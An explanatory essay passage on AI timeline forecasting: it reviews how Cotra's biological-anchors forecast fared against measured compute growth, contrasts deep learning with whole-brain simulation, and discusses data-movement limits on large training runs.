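Holden Karnofsky, who then helped lead Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the specific criticisms but defended the method in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* as a way to set limits on the date of transformative AI. He argued that if computers are likely to reach even some of the extreme anchors this century, transformative AI looks feasible this century, whether or not the brain is a good model for it. A favourable comment on Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* compares the framework to a climate model and adds that people who think data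 is the bottleneck can enter a trend for data instead.

Karnofsky's defence is a better argument that AI will not take very long than that it will arrive late, because an upper limit of 10⁴¹ operations does not rule out a method that needs only 10²⁷.

#### How the forecast fared

By 2026, Cotra's median looked much too late. Astral Codex Ten puts most current forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human abilities in all areas, between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Cotra's largest error was in her estimate of algorithmic progress. She started from a finding that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program had halved every 16 months, but she assumed slower progress for transformative AI, about 30% per year. Leading AI models actually became about three times as efficient each year.

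Astral Codex Ten reports that effective computation, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of algorithms, grew 10.7-fold per year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. The table shows the effect of this difference on when effective computation reaches the medium-horizon anchor of 3 × 10³⁴ operations, starting from about 10²³ for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020.

| Growth in effective computation per year | Time needed | Year reached |
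|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (Cotra's rates after 2025) | 29 years | 2049 |
| 3.6-fold | 21 years | 2041 |
| 10.7-fold | 11 years | 2031 |

This calculation leaves out the other anchors and the limit on spending, but its result is close to those of the full models. When John Crox put the measured growth rates into a 2023 version of Tom Davidson's model, its forecast changed from 2043 to 2030.

If computation grows 10.7-fold a year, a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s moves the forecast date by only about one year. The forecast depends much more on how fast computation grows than on the comparison with the brain. This supports Nostalgebraist's general point that one or two parameters largely determine the result. It also explains how the corrected model can give a plausible date even if Yudkowsky is right that brains are a poor guide to AI.

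Astral Codex Ten credits Cotra with predicting that progress would come from more computation and would be smooth enough to measure, but leaves open whether she chose her anchors through good judgement or luck. No new method of the kind Yudkowsky expected has replaced deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, but his broader prediction that AI would arrive before 2050 now looks likely to be right.

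### How AI took another route

Some neuroscientists have proposed simulation as a path to general intelligence. *Simulating the whole brain as an alternative way to achieve AGI* (2023), from the Fudan project behind the Digital Brain, presents the project's whole-brain model as one such path. The European Human Brain Project also set out to simulate a human brain and ran for ten years. The article describes The Virtual Brain as one of the European project's most successful results. The Virtual Brain uses one set of equations for each brain region and has helped in studies of epilepsy.

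AI companies trained dense artificial neural networks on text, images and computer code instead of simulating brains. The computation in these networks consists mainly of large matrix multiplications, which suit GPUs far better than delivering spikes between simulated neurons does. The networks have no spikes, no 0.1-millisecond time steps and no wiring taken from a brain.

Training also suits parallel hardware because it can process many examples at once. A thousand GPUs can each process a different text and combine their updates into one set of weights. A simulated brain has to process its experiences in order. At the Digital Brain's real-time factor of 65, simulating 32 years of life would take about 2,100 years, even if the model could learn.

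This approach has produced systems that can do far more than any brain simulation. In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten wrote that AI systems could do most tasks that take people seconds, were making progress on tasks that take hours, and were close to doing tasks that take a day. By the end of the year, they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

CerebroSim has about as many neurons as a human brain but performs no tasks. Slow progress in brain simulation is therefore not evidence that AI will progress slowly, and building an AI that does a day's skilled work wouldn't show that anyone can copy a brain. The survey's median forecast of 2125 for human brain emulation is compatible with AGI in the 2030s, although a capable enough AI might make emulation possible sooner.

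### Data movement in AI training

AI training shares one problem with brain simulation. Each training step needs the weights from the step before. Within a step, the data must pass through the network's layers in order and then back to calculate how the weights should change. The GPUs share the work of each layer and have to exchange their results. Adding GPUs without increasing the number of examples per step leaves each GPU with less to compute between exchanges, so communication takes up a growing share of the time.

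In *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024), Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph estimated how large a training run can get before moving data becomes a serious limit. For a three-month run, their model predicts that GPUs begin to lose a significant share of their efficiency above about 10²⁸ operations, a hundred times more than the largest run at the time. At recent growth rates, companies would reach that size in about three years. Delays in moving data would make it impossible to finish a run above about 10³¹ operations in three months, however many chips were used.

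To do 10²⁸ operations in three months, a company would need about 3 million H100s running at 40% of their matrix units' peak speed. Faster chips reduce that number, but link bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed, so it becomes harder to overlap communication with computation.

In the corrected version of Cotra's forecast, the medium-horizon anchor of 3 × 10³⁴ operations with 2020 methods shrinks to about 2 × 10²⁹ by 2031 if algorithms keep tripling in efficiency each year. This is well below the ceiling of 10³¹ but about 20 times the level at which efficiency begins to fall. Data movement could therefore delay the training or make it more expensive, but would not rule it out.

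Companies can also change the training to suit their machines. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph conclude that much larger runs may be feasible if GPUs can process more examples per step without learning less from each, or if models have fewer and wider layers. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google instead had groups of chips train separately for many steps, exchange only part of their weights at a time and continue computing while the data travelled. This cut the bandwidth needed by a factor of about 100, with similar results for models with billions of weights.

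Brain simulators also delay and combine their messages, but their designers have less freedom than AI engineers, who can redesign the network itself as long as it still learns. In a faithful brain model, a spike has to arrive when the brain's wiring requires it, and many short connections can't be replaced with a few long ones just to make the simulation run faster.
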